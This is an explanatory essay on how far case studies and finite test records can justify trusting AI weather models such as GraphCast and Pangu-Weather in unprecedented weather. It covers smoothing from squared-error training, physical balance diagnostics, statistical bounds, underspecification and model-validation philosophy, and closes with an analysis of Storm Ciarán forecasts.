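# Can case studies show that an AI weather model will behave physically in situations it has never met?

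## How AI weather models work and what "physical" and "unseen" mean

AI weather models are neural networks that forecast the weather after training on decades of past weather. They became prominent in 2022 and 2023, when Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on most standard measures of accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Leading forecasting centres have since begun using such models daily. Most of them contain no equations of atmospheric physics, so researchers study how they handled particular storms, heatwaves and floods, hoping to learn whether their forecasts will also be reliable in unprecedented weather.

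### Two ways to make a ten-day forecast

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid. It uses the equations of motion, heat and mass to calculate how each quantity changes over a short interval, updates the grid, and repeats the process until it has simulated ten days. It represents clouds and other processes too small for the grid with approximate formulas called parameterisations. The usual benchmark is HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid points are roughly ten kilometres apart, and a ten-day run takes about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores. ECMWF also runs the IFS ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The spread among them indicates how uncertain the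 forecast is.

An AI weather model replaces the equations with a learned function. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the step that the leading models share as

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

where x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, N is the neural network, and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. In training, the network receives a past state and predicts the next one. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the prediction closer to what followed. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input.

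The past states come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of global weather. ERA5 combines observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model, which fill the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. The training data therefore partly reflect that model's equations, so an AI model can learn physical relations from them.

GraphCast takes the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the change to add to the present one. Each state holds 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points, or about 236 million numbers. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one specialised chip. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained the model on data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later years. It beat HRES on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast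 reaches).

Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Bi, Xie and colleagues (*Pangu-Weather*, 2022) chain them in as few steps as possible, because errors build up with each pass. A seven-day forecast takes seven passes through the 24-hour network. A 23-hour forecast takes three 6-hour steps, one 3-hour step and two 1-hour steps. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues chained only the one-hour network, its forecasts stayed skilful for 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network.

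This method does not include conservation of mass or Newton's laws. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *PhysMetrics.Weather* that there are "no guarantees" that the forecasts agree with known physical laws. This does not mean that the forecasts break those laws. Reproducing the physics in ERA5 lowers the training error, so a network may well learn a lot of it. Researchers have to test how much it learns and under what conditions.

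### Why squared error gives a smoothed forecast

GraphCast is deterministic, meaning it gives a single forecast. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome, which has a side effect that makes almost every extreme event harder to interpret.

Suppose that, given today's weather, a storm is equally likely to pass just north or just south of a town in the northern hemisphere. Winds there circle a low anticlockwise, so the northern track brings the town a westerly gale of, say, 20 metres per second (+20), and the southern track an easterly gale of the same strength (−20). A forecast of the westerly gale has an error of zero half the time and 40 the other half, so its expected squared error is 800. A forecast of no wind is always wrong by 20, so its expected squared error is only 400, even though neither track brings calm. If the northern track had a 70 per cent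 chance, the best forecast by this measure would be the weighted average, a moderate westerly wind of 8 metres per second.

A forecast that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place is counted wrong twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives how large a forecast's variations should be to minimise squared error. If a quantity has a variance of 1, and a forecast of it has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth, the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is smallest when σ = ρ. A forecast that correlates 0.6 with the truth therefore scores best when its swings are 60 per cent as large as the real ones. Correlation falls with lead time, fastest for small features, so these fade first.

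Kasteleyn and colleagues measured the fading in forecasts for 2020. For each model, they found the wavelength below which the forecast winds have less than half the energy of the winds in ERA5. For GraphCast, this wavelength grew from 320 kilometres at 12 hours to 1,127 kilometres at ten days. For Pangu-Weather, which is trained on absolute instead of squared error, it grew from 269 to 505 kilometres. For HRES, it stayed at 112 kilometres throughout, because each run of the equations produces a single track for a storm.

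Probabilistic models avoid blurring by producing many forecasts, each a possible course of the weather. In the example of the town, about half of the forecasts should show a westerly gale and half an easterly one. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts each forecast from different random noise. ECMWF trains its model, AIFS-CRPS, on a score that compares a whole set of forecasts with the outcome. A deterministic model can also avoid blurring. Subich and colleagues changed the training score to count errors in the strength of features separately from errors in their placing, and briefly retrained GraphCast on it. By their measure, the smallest scale the model represents properly shrank from 1,250 to 160 kilometres.

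So when a deterministic model makes a storm too weak, it may not have learned how intense storms work, or uncertainty about the storm's position may have flattened the forecast. A single event is often not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Three senses of "physical"

People can mean different things when they call a forecast physical. The simplest meaning is that the outcome is correct. For example, a storm arrives where and when the model predicted, with the predicted wind and rain. Nearly all standard scores measure this, but they give little information about how the model produced the forecast. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExtremePhysBench* that an error in forecast rainfall does not show whether the winds brought in too little moisture or the local air held too little water.

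In a more demanding sense, a model behaves physically if the variables it predicts are correctly related to each other. Researchers test these relations with physical diagnostics, which are quantities computed from several variables at once. Three balances come up often in this literature.

Hydrostatic balance is the balance between gravity, which pulls air down, and the pressure difference that pushes it up. Warm air is less dense, so a warm layer is thicker than a cold one between the same two pressures. Between 850 and 500 hectopascals (roughly 1.5 and 5.5 kilometres up), one degree of warming thickens the layer by about 15 metres. Even if its temperatures look good, a forecast that warms this layer by five degrees without thickening it violates hydrostatic balance.

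Geostrophic balance links wind to pressure. Away from the equator and well above the ground, the force from high towards low pressure roughly cancels the Coriolis force, the sideways deflection due to the Earth's rotation. The wind then blows along the lines of equal pressure, faster where they lie closer together. At 45 degrees latitude, a surface of constant pressure that drops 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres corresponds to a wind of a little under 10 metres per second. A deep low without strong winds around it would clearly violate this balance. Because geostrophic wind depends on the slope of the pressure field, computing it also makes visible small-scale noise that can't be seen on a pressure map. *FastNet* (2025) describes honeycomb patterns in the geostrophic winds computed from the output of one AI model.

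Near the centre of a storm the air moves in tight curves, and the centrifugal force joins in. Gradient-wind balance includes all three forces:

u²/r + fu = G

Here u is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, f the strength of the Coriolis effect and G the pressure force. At 50 degrees latitude and 200 kilometres from the centre, a pressure gradient that would sustain a wind of 40 metres per second in straight flow sustains only about 21 metres per second around a low. Charlton-Perez and colleagues therefore computed gradient winds as well as geostrophic ones for Storm Ciarán in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023).

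The real atmosphere satisfies none of these balances exactly. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, stress that departures from balance drive changes in the weather, and that large departures are expected in fronts and violent storms. A good forecast should therefore depart from balance about as much as the real atmosphere does, and in the same places.

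Smoothing makes this hard to judge. The geostrophic relation is linear, and the hydrostatic one nearly so, which means that the average of two balanced states is also balanced. In the example of the town, the averaged forecast has no wind and no pressure gradient, so it passes the geostrophic test perfectly. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that the hydrostatic imbalance in AI forecasts fell below that of ERA5 as lead time grew, and they attributed this to smoothing. But they also note that most of the imbalance in ERA5 comes from the way its makers combine and interpolate data, so some of the difference may be harmless. An imbalance larger than ERA5's is easier to interpret. By day ten, the winds of FuXi, another AI model, departed from geostrophic balance by 29 metres per second more than those of ERA5.

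The most demanding sense of "physical" is that the model responds correctly when conditions change. Removing the moisture from the air around a developing hurricane should make the hurricane die out. Adding a dip to the pressure field without matching winds should make the air start to move and then turn until wind and pressure balance. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran tests like these to find out whether Pangu-Weather had captured the dynamics of the atmosphere or only matched patterns that keep the error small. A model could reproduce every familiar relation among variables and still respond incorrectly, because the relations it learned might hold only for combinations that occur in nature.

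Accuracy alone does not prove physical behaviour in this last sense, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues show. They trained a network on ERA5 with the pairs reversed, so that it predicts yesterday's weather from today's. Friction and mixing should make this practically impossible, since a physics-based model run backwards magnifies tiny errors until it fails. But the reversed network stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. They attribute this to training data that leave out the small, fast motions through which errors would grow rapidly. If they are right, the network learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, which also helps it forecast the large-scale weather so well.

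### Four degrees of "unseen"

Every forecast is for a situation the model has not met, if only because a weather state described by 236 million numbers never repeats exactly. It therefore helps to distinguish four degrees of unfamiliarity.

| Degree | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New date | The day, but not the kind of weather | An ordinary winter storm in a year after the training data end |
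| Local record | A value beyond anything in the historical data for that place and time of year | The rainfall in Dubai in 2024 |
| Outside the training distribution | Something unlike anything in the training data, anywhere on the globe | A tropical cyclone stronger than any in the training data |
| Different climate | The background conditions of all weather | A world several degrees warmer |

Standard tests mostly score models on new dates. A local record goes further beyond the training data, but the difference can be smaller than it sounds, because a global model learns from the whole globe. In their review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe how GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS forecast the Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in the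 training data. The proposed explanation, called translocation, is that the models had learned from similar events in other regions.

An event is outside the training distribution if the training data contain nothing similar for the model to learn from. Researchers often speak of gray swans, events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data hold few or no examples. A gray swan for one region may be only a local record if the same kind of event has happened elsewhere. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. A cyclone of unprecedented strength still has familiar surroundings, and someone has to decide which of its features make it new. Researchers are not always careful about this. In their summary, Messori and colleagues refer to record-breaking events that lie outside the training distribution, but the largest study they rely on counts records at single grid points,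 and many of those values must have occurred somewhere else.

A different climate changes the conditions for every forecast, even on ordinary days. Some of this change is already under way. Lam and colleagues found that a version of GraphCast trained on data up to 2020 forecast the weather of 2021 better than one trained on data up to 2017. They suspect that it had learned recent trends, though three more years of data may have helped even without such trends.

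The same four degrees apply to physics-based models, but the range of past weather does not limit their equations. Their parameterisations are less reliable than the equations, because formulas that work well in most conditions may do worse in extreme ones.

### Case studies, guarantees and the question

A case study is a close examination of how one or more models forecast a chosen weather event. It can cover all three senses of "physical", and the event can be unseen to any degree, as long as it has already occurred. The result is an observation about that event.

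A structural guarantee is a property that holds for every input because of how the model is built. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of putting physics into a neural model. A hard constraint is built into the architecture. For example, the network might predict the heights of the pressure surfaces, and a fixed formula would then compute the temperatures from them. A soft constraint adds a penalty for imbalance during training. A hybrid model couples the network to a solver for the equations of motion. A hard constraint gives a structural guarantee, up to rounding error. A soft constraint only makes violations less common on the training data, so the model's behavior on other inputs still has to be tested.

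A guarantee also covers only the relation it imposes, so a model can conserve mass perfectly and still forecast the storm in the wrong country. Being physics-based doesn't ensure that a model handles every physical quantity correctly, either. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that over ten days the physics-based model HRES lost water at about 0.10 per cent a day relative to the trend in ERA5, while the AI model GraphCast gained it at about 0.18 per cent a day.

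Few AI weather models come with structural guarantees, so trust in them must rest largely on observed behaviour. Suppose a model has behaved physically, in a stated sense, in every event researchers have examined. How far does that justify expecting it to do so again in an event that is unseen to a higher degree: a local record, an event outside the training distribution, or the weather of a different climate?

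## What a finite set of test cases can prove

Getting from a clean record to trust in future forecasts takes an assumption that the record itself cannot supply. Written out, the inference is:

1. The model behaved physically in all n events that researchers examined.
2. Future events resemble those n events in every respect that affects whether the model behaves physically.
3. Therefore the model will probably behave physically in future events.

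Observation establishes only the first line. The second is about weather that has not happened, and nobody fully knows which respects matter for a neural network. The assumption is usually reasonable for an ordinary storm on a new date, but doubtful for an event outside the training distribution. Even where the second line holds, the size of n limits how high a probability "probably" can indicate.

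### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose the events are independent draws from one population, and the model fails on a fraction p of that population. It then gets through n events without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than this, so clean a record would turn up less than one time in twenty.

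| Cases, all without failure | Upper bound on failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 820 | 0.365% | 0.366% |

The last column uses a shortcut from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might put its risk at zero. They gave it for more than 30 patients because it overshoots at small n, as the table shows. Winkler, Smith and Fryback call it the Rule of Three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and note that it requires independent trials.

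Passing twenty test cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that fails on one event in ten still has a 12 per cent chance of passing all twenty. With 820 cases, the bound on the failure rate is tight enough to be useful, but it applies only to the population those cases came from.

Now let 1 per cent of future events be of a kind absent from the tests, such as hurricanes stronger than any on record. The overall failure rate is

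0.99 × p_familiar + 0.01 × p_new

The 820 clean cases limit p_familiar to about 0.37 per cent, but p_new could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Even if the model failed on every new event, the overall failure rate would be between 1 and about 1.4 per cent, so a low overall rate does not show that the model can handle new events.

Even eight million more familiar cases would not constrain p_new. A random sample of 820 future events would help, because it would include about eight of the new kind, but nobody can sample events that have not happened yet. Even if all eight were clean, they would only lower the upper bound on p_new to 31 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would take 299 clean cases of the new kind, which at this frequency means waiting for roughly 30,000 events.

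The upper bound also assumes that the test cases are independent, but storms in one season often form over the same unusually warm or cool water and follow the same jet stream, the band of strong high-level wind that steers them. A model that handles that jet stream well will probably handle most of the storms along it well, and these storms will not reveal a weakness that appears only under a different jet stream. In the extreme case, where all storms under one pattern pass or fail together, twenty storms from four patterns amount to four tests, and the upper bound rises from 13.9 to 52.7 per cent.

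Real storms fall in between. A rough correction from survey statistics divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With four groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, twenty storms count as about seven independent ones, and the bound is around 36 per cent. The 0.5 is a guess, and the correlation would be hard to estimate for physical failures of AI weather models, because one needs failures to see whether they cluster.

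The same caution applies to other ways of making the sample look large. A heatwave that covers thousands of grid points for several days is still one case. Ten forecasts of the same storm, started on successive days, share most of their circumstances. Running four AI models on one storm still tests each model on only one storm.

Finally, for the calculation to hold, researchers must define failure before they look at the forecasts, and they must not choose cases by their results. Case studies usually start from events that turned out extreme, and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that this selection alone can make a sound forecast look biased.

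### Weather that never repeats

A stronger objection to the second line is that future weather never closely resembles past weather. It comes from analogue forecasting, an older method in which the forecaster finds a past day whose weather map resembles today's and predicts whatever followed. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere and found many mediocre matches but no good ones. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on a US government climate website, reports a 1994 estimate by Huug van den Dool that it would take about 10³⁰ years for two flow patterns to match within observational error over an area about the size of the Northern Hemisphere. A match over the whole globe would take longer still, and AI weather models train on about 40 years of data.

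The number is so large because the probabilities of matching each part of a weather pattern multiply. Suppose that 30 independent numbers describe the pattern, and that each past value has a one in ten chance of being close enough to the present one. The probability that all 30 match is then one in 10³⁰. If only three numbers had to match, the probability would be one in a thousand, and a few years of daily maps would be enough to find a match.

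*The prediction of future from the past* derives this kind of limit from Kac's lemma, a theorem about how long a system takes to return to a given set of states. The average wait is one divided by the fraction of time the system spends in those states. The rarest states therefore take longest to recur, which is a problem for anyone studying extremes. On this analysis, the obstacle is the effective number of independent quantities.

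AI weather models nevertheless make skilful forecasts from 40 years of data, so the pessimistic reading must be partly wrong. Van den Dool's calculation partly explains why, because it allowed for good matches over small areas, or where two or three numbers capture the pattern. A model that forecasts in short steps mostly needs matches over small areas. Even a wind of 50 metres per second carries air only about 1,100 kilometres in six hours, so the weather over Ireland six hours from now depends mainly on the air within roughly that distance now. Local patterns of this size recur often, and a global model can also learn them from other regions.

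The other part of the answer is that a neural network fits a smooth function from one state to the next. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that analogue forecasting instead looks up the nearest past case, which is why it works so badly as the number of dimensions grows. They also suspect that the old estimates assumed too much error growth. To test this, they used a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables, representing large-scale weather, coupled to 256 fast ones. In a network trained on the slow variables alone, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the full system. ERA5 also leaves out small, fast motions, so learning from it may take far less data than the old estimates implied. How much data it would take is still an open theoretical problem.

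The reply answers the objection to ordinary forecasting, but it changes what a case study can be evidence of. The whole atmosphere never returns to a tested state, so we can't trust the forecast of a new storm on the grounds that the storm is nearly the same as one the model forecast well. Trust has to rest on the network having learned a function that is still right for the new state.

A lookup method and a fitted line can both be built from ten points on the line y = 2x, at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. At x = 3.5, the lookup returns 6 or 8, and the fitted line gives the correct 7. At x = 20, the lookup returns 20, the value at x = 10, and the fitted line gives 40. But infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, and they take every possible value at x = 20, so the points cannot show whether the relation continues and 40 is right. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that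 relations learned from finite samples need not hold in unobserved conditions, and that extending them takes explicit assumptions about how they continue. The local patterns near the core of an unprecedented storm may be outside the range of the data, as x = 20 is here, even if the weather around the storm is familiar.

### Equal scores, different models

In machine learning, the problem of the many curves is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind as the training data that developers set aside for testing. A good score on held-out data is evidence that a model will do well on more data of that kind. But it doesn't show which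 of the equally good models the procedure has returned, and those models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people transmit the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the growth in early case counts depends only on this difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 a day, with cases doubling every week, so early data cannot distinguish them. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of β and D whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on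 the arbitrary value of D at which the search began.

They then looked for the same effect in full-sized neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The classifiers scored nearly the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test gave little indication of its score on the pixelated images, so choosing the best performer on the standard test would not have helped. The effect also appeared in a larger model trained on far more data. Across 30 versions of that model, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on the standard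 test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

These figures show two problems. The fall from 76 to 20 per cent happened to all 50 classifiers and is much bigger than the differences among them. A shared failure like this can come from something the training data lack, or from a misleading correlation that every model learns. Only the spread among the seeds shows underspecification. Because of underspecification, a case study of a weather model tests only one trained network. The next version, retrained with the same recipe, could match it on every standard score and still handle an unprecedented storm differently.

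Developers can also use the spread as a warning, by training several copies of an AI weather model with different seeds and running them all on strange inputs. If the forecasts diverge much more than they do on ordinary days, the training data did not determine the behaviour. If they stay close together, the copies may be right or may share an error, as the classifiers largely did. It is uncertain how far results from image recognition apply to weather, because pixelation is an artificial change, whereas a record storm follows the same physical laws as an ordinary one.

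Physical checks narrow the range of possible models, though usually not to a single one. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) set this out formally in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*. They consider the set of all rules of motion that satisfy the tested physical relations. Each further relation can only shrink this set, and a complete list of relations would leave just the true rule. But researchers can test only some relations, and the rules that remain may be far from the true one.

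A point moving around a circle makes this concrete. Its motion follows

dx/dt = −ωy, dy/dt = ωx

where ω sets the speed of rotation. The distance from the centre never changes, whatever the value of ω. A check on that distance is therefore a perfectly good conservation test, and a model that moves the point at double speed, or backwards, passes it. In the same way, a weather model could keep wind and pressure in balance at every step and still move a storm too slowly.

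Lassen and colleagues also looked for such differences in practice. They studied the winter circulation in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, and how waves rising from below strengthen or weaken it over the following days. They used 772 starting dates in ERA5 to work out which earlier wave conditions predicted the later circulation, then checked whether Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third AI model, FengWu, preserved those relations. Each model departed from ERA5 differently, and the usual measures of forecast error did not reveal this. The study shows that models forecasters use can have good forecast scores but different dynamics. It is not a clean demonstration of underspecification, because the three models differ in design and training as well as in their random seeds.

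### Verification, and a more modest standard

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Their examples were models of groundwater and of chemical reactions in rock, which US agencies were using to judge whether a nuclear waste site would be safe. But they expected the conclusion to hold for many other models, and they mentioned artificial intelligence by name.

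Inferring that a model is correct because its predictions came true is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. For example, someone promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds her at home revising can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in on a sunny day.

The other part is about models of natural systems, which need inputs that scientists know only incompletely and leave out processes below a certain scale. The measurements used to check these models also depend on assumptions. Several models can therefore fit the same observations, and two errors in one model can cancel out. For example, a weather model with too much moisture and too little rising air might produce the right rainfall.

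Oreskes and colleagues were especially critical of a practice that closely resembles modern machine learning. Hydrologists would split their data in two, tune the model on the first part, test it on the second, and call it verified if its results matched the data. The first test usually went badly, so they tuned the model again, this time using the second part of the data as well. In one review of five later checks on models that had fitted past data well, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some models misrepresented the system, and in other cases conditions changed in ways the modellers had not foreseen. Several relied on short records that did not cover the natural range of conditions.

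Rykiel (1996), writing for ecological modellers, found that some authors considered validation essential, others considered it impossible, and others thought that models could only be invalidated. Oreskes and colleagues held that agreement with observations partially confirms a model, and that the support grows with the number and variety of the tests. They also saw value in testing a model in conditions irrelevant to its intended use, which some engineers thought wasteful. They argued that success in unfamiliar conditions supports the ideas behind the model and that failure helps to locate its limits.

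Their conclusion is hard to dispute, but it applies to every weather model, not only AI ones. HRES uses approximate formulas for clouds and starts from incomplete data, so nobody can verify it in this sense either, yet forecasters rely on it every day. Because every model fails this standard, it is little help in deciding which models to trust, and for what.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true. Testing for truth makes little sense because scientists normally know already that a model is false in some respects, having simplified it on purpose. Calling a model "confirmed" can even do harm, by leading people to trust results that the simplifications have distorted. Adequacy can mean that the model succeeds on one occasion, or that it is very likely to succeed whenever people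 use it in a specified way and in specified circumstances. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise of the sea as a hurricane approaches. Its purpose is to predict whether the water at certain places on the US coast will pass set danger levels within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, and the circumstances include a climate like today's.

Climate scientists already work this way, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract. After doubts arose about some models in a recent international collection, scientists gave those models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate some other quantities.

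Adequacy for a purpose is a more useful standard than truth for AI weather models. A model may well be adequate for forecasting tomorrow's temperature in an ordinary week even if it would respond wrongly to an experiment that never occurs in nature. Errors that cancel are acceptable too, provided they keep cancelling. But the sampling problem returns once the purpose is stated. Parker distinguishes direct tests, which sample the intended kind of use, from indirect tests, which examine performance in other circumstances. How much a direct test supports a model depends on the size of the sample, whether it is random, and whether its cases were unusually easy or hard. If the purpose is to warn of unprecedented storms, past storms provide only indirect tests. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. If the land around the reactor is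 rugged, success in simulating other materials over simple terrain gives the model only weak support.

Parker also counts how a model is built as evidence, which gives physics-based models an advantage in unseen weather. Laboratory work and engineering, as well as past storms, support their equations of motion, though their formulas for clouds have much less support. A neural network's construction is harder to use as evidence because it is unclear what its parameters mean. In a later handbook chapter with the same title, Parker (2024) lists this opacity and the shortage of observations among the main obstacles to judging a model.

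The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a climate model is adequate for the purpose they care about. Parker accepts this, but suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still useful, such as showing what could happen instead of predicting what will. Forecasters could likewise take an AI model's forecast of a record flood as a reason to look more closely, long before they would trust the exact amount of rain it predicts or a forecast of no flood.

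### What a single case can do

A single case can refute a general claim. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the Dubai rainfall of 2024, which refuted the claim that AI weather models can never forecast rainfall beyond the local record. One badly unbalanced forecast is likewise enough to refute the more favorable claim that a model always keeps wind and pressure in balance. However, Oreskes and colleagues point out that a mismatch shows that something is wrong without showing what. The forecast may have started from poor data, or the reference used to judge it may have been wrong. Researchers have to rule these out before they blame the model.

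A case can also raise confidence, by an amount that depends on how a wrong model would have done. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let "sound" mean that the model has learned the physical relation in question, and "unsound" that it has learned a substitute that works only in familiar weather. After the model passes a test,

odds that it is sound = earlier odds × P(pass if sound) / P(pass if unsound)

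Suppose a model is as likely to be sound as unsound before testing. If a sound model passes an ordinary winter storm 95 per cent of the time and an unsound one 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is sound from 50 to 51 per cent. On a harder case that a sound model still passes 95 per cent of the time but an unsound one only 10 per cent, a single pass raises it from 50 to 90 per cent. Twenty passes on ordinary storms, even if fully independent, raise it only to 75 per cent. These inputs are invented, and in practice people will disagree about them, but a few hard cases can provide more evidence than many easy ones.

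A failure also tells us little if a sound model would probably have failed too. Because of smoothing, a deterministic model that has learned storm physics well may still forecast a violent storm too weakly a week ahead. If a sound model would fail such a test 70 per cent of the time and an unsound one 90 per cent, a failure lowers the probability that the model is sound from 50 per cent to just 44. The same failure in a twelve-hour forecast, when the storm's track is nearly certain, would be much stronger evidence against it.

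The most informative test cases are those where a specific rival explanation would lead to a different forecast. Suppose the rival explanation is that a model can only reproduce storms as strong as those it has seen. A successful forecast of an ordinary storm can't distinguish this from real understanding of storms, because both would lead to the same forecast. But if a storm is well beyond the strongest in the training data, a model limited in this way would forecast it too weak, so a correct forecast would be strong evidence against the rival explanation. Such storms are rare, which is one reason some researchers have retrained models on data without strong cyclones.

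## What case studies of single storms have found

In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Andrew Charlton-Perez and ten colleagues examined Storm Ciarán, which killed at least 16 people in northern Europe in November 2023. Others have copied their case study.

### Storm Ciarán

Ciarán's central pressure fell from 988 to 954 hectopascals in 24 hours as the storm crossed the Atlantic. Gusts in Brittany exceeded 51 metres per second, and England recorded its lowest November pressure.

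The study covers four AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, and two versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet, all trained on data from before 2023. Each started from the same ECMWF analysis as HRES, so different starting data cannot explain why the AI forecasts differed from that of HRES. An analysis is a best estimate of the current weather that combines observations with a short forecast. The first set of forecasts began 48 hours before the winds peaked.

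| | Lowest pressure (hPa) | Peak wind 10 metres above the surface (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF analysis | 954 | 34 |
| ERA5 | 954 | 30 |
| Six physics-based forecasts | 950–953 | 30–40 |
| Four AI forecasts | 951–955 | 25–26 |

The AI models forecast the track and the pressure about as well as the physics-based models. But they missed the rapid strengthening of the wind that began about 30 hours into the forecast, and all four ended up with winds well below even those in ERA5, their training data. A shortfall of this size matters because insurers' loss estimates often grow with the cube of the amount by which gusts exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 20 metres per second, lowering the gust speed from 30 to 25.5 would cut the estimated loss by more than 80 per cent.

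Charlton-Perez and colleagues then compared maps of the storm's structure 18 and 24 hours into forecasts that started a day later. All four AI models put the low under the left exit of the jet streak, the fastest stretch of the jet stream. Air spreading out aloft there lowers the pressure beneath, and this was a large part of why Ciarán deepened so fast. The models also reproduced the shape of the warm sector (the wedge of warm air between the fronts) and the broad stream of strong wind inside it.

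The AI models were less accurate on the storm's narrower features. In ERA5, a sharp boundary between warm and cold air bends back around the north-western side of the low, and none of the AI models made it sharp enough. Along the same boundary, ERA5 and HRES have a thin strip of strong vorticity, or local spin, which was broader and weaker in the AI models. Only some of the AI models formed the pocket of warm air that becomes cut off at the centre of a mature storm. At the 850-hectopascal level, winds peaked at 48 to 50 metres per second in ERA5 and HRES. The peak winds were 4 to 6 metres per second too weak in GraphCast and the first FourCastNet, and 6 to 8 too weak in the other two models.

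### Was the wind out of balance with the pressure?

A forecast with accurate pressure but weak wind seems to violate the balances that link the two, and a real violation would be a physical fault. Suppose that, in straight flow at 50 degrees latitude, the pressure gradient balances a wind of 30 metres per second but the wind is only 25. The pressure force then exceeds the Coriolis force, and the difference accelerates the air towards low pressure by about 2 metres per second every hour. A storm could not stay in that state for long. Coarse resolution does not explain the mismatch, because a coarse grid that flattens the pressure gradient also weakens the wind that balances it. A forecast with the right gradient should therefore also have the right wind, allowing for friction near the ground.

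Charlton-Perez and colleagues obtained forecasts from the physics-based model behind ERA5, which has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres. Those forecasts did not have the weak winds, so neither the grid spacing nor the training data can fully explain the weak winds.

The December 2023 preprint of *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* suggested that the AI models did not reproduce the band of strong wind because their winds had lost gradient-wind balance. It said that the AI models had captured the strong pressure gradients, and that physics-based models produce the band because their winds stay close to this balance. The published version reports a calculation of the balanced winds. After smoothing, the strongest gradient winds were not clearly different between the AI and physics-based models, and the gap between actual and gradient wind was similar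 in both. The published version therefore does not attribute the problem to lost balance, and says that flaws in the slope and curvature of the pressure field are a more likely cause.

Curvature can strongly affect the wind. The pressure gradient in the earlier example, which sustains about 21 metres per second at 200 kilometres from the centre of a low, would sustain about 25 at 400 kilometres. A forecast with the right central pressure can therefore have the wrong wind and still be balanced. But this explanation also has a weakness, because a flawed pressure field should have produced weaker gradient winds as well, and the calculation did not clearly find them.

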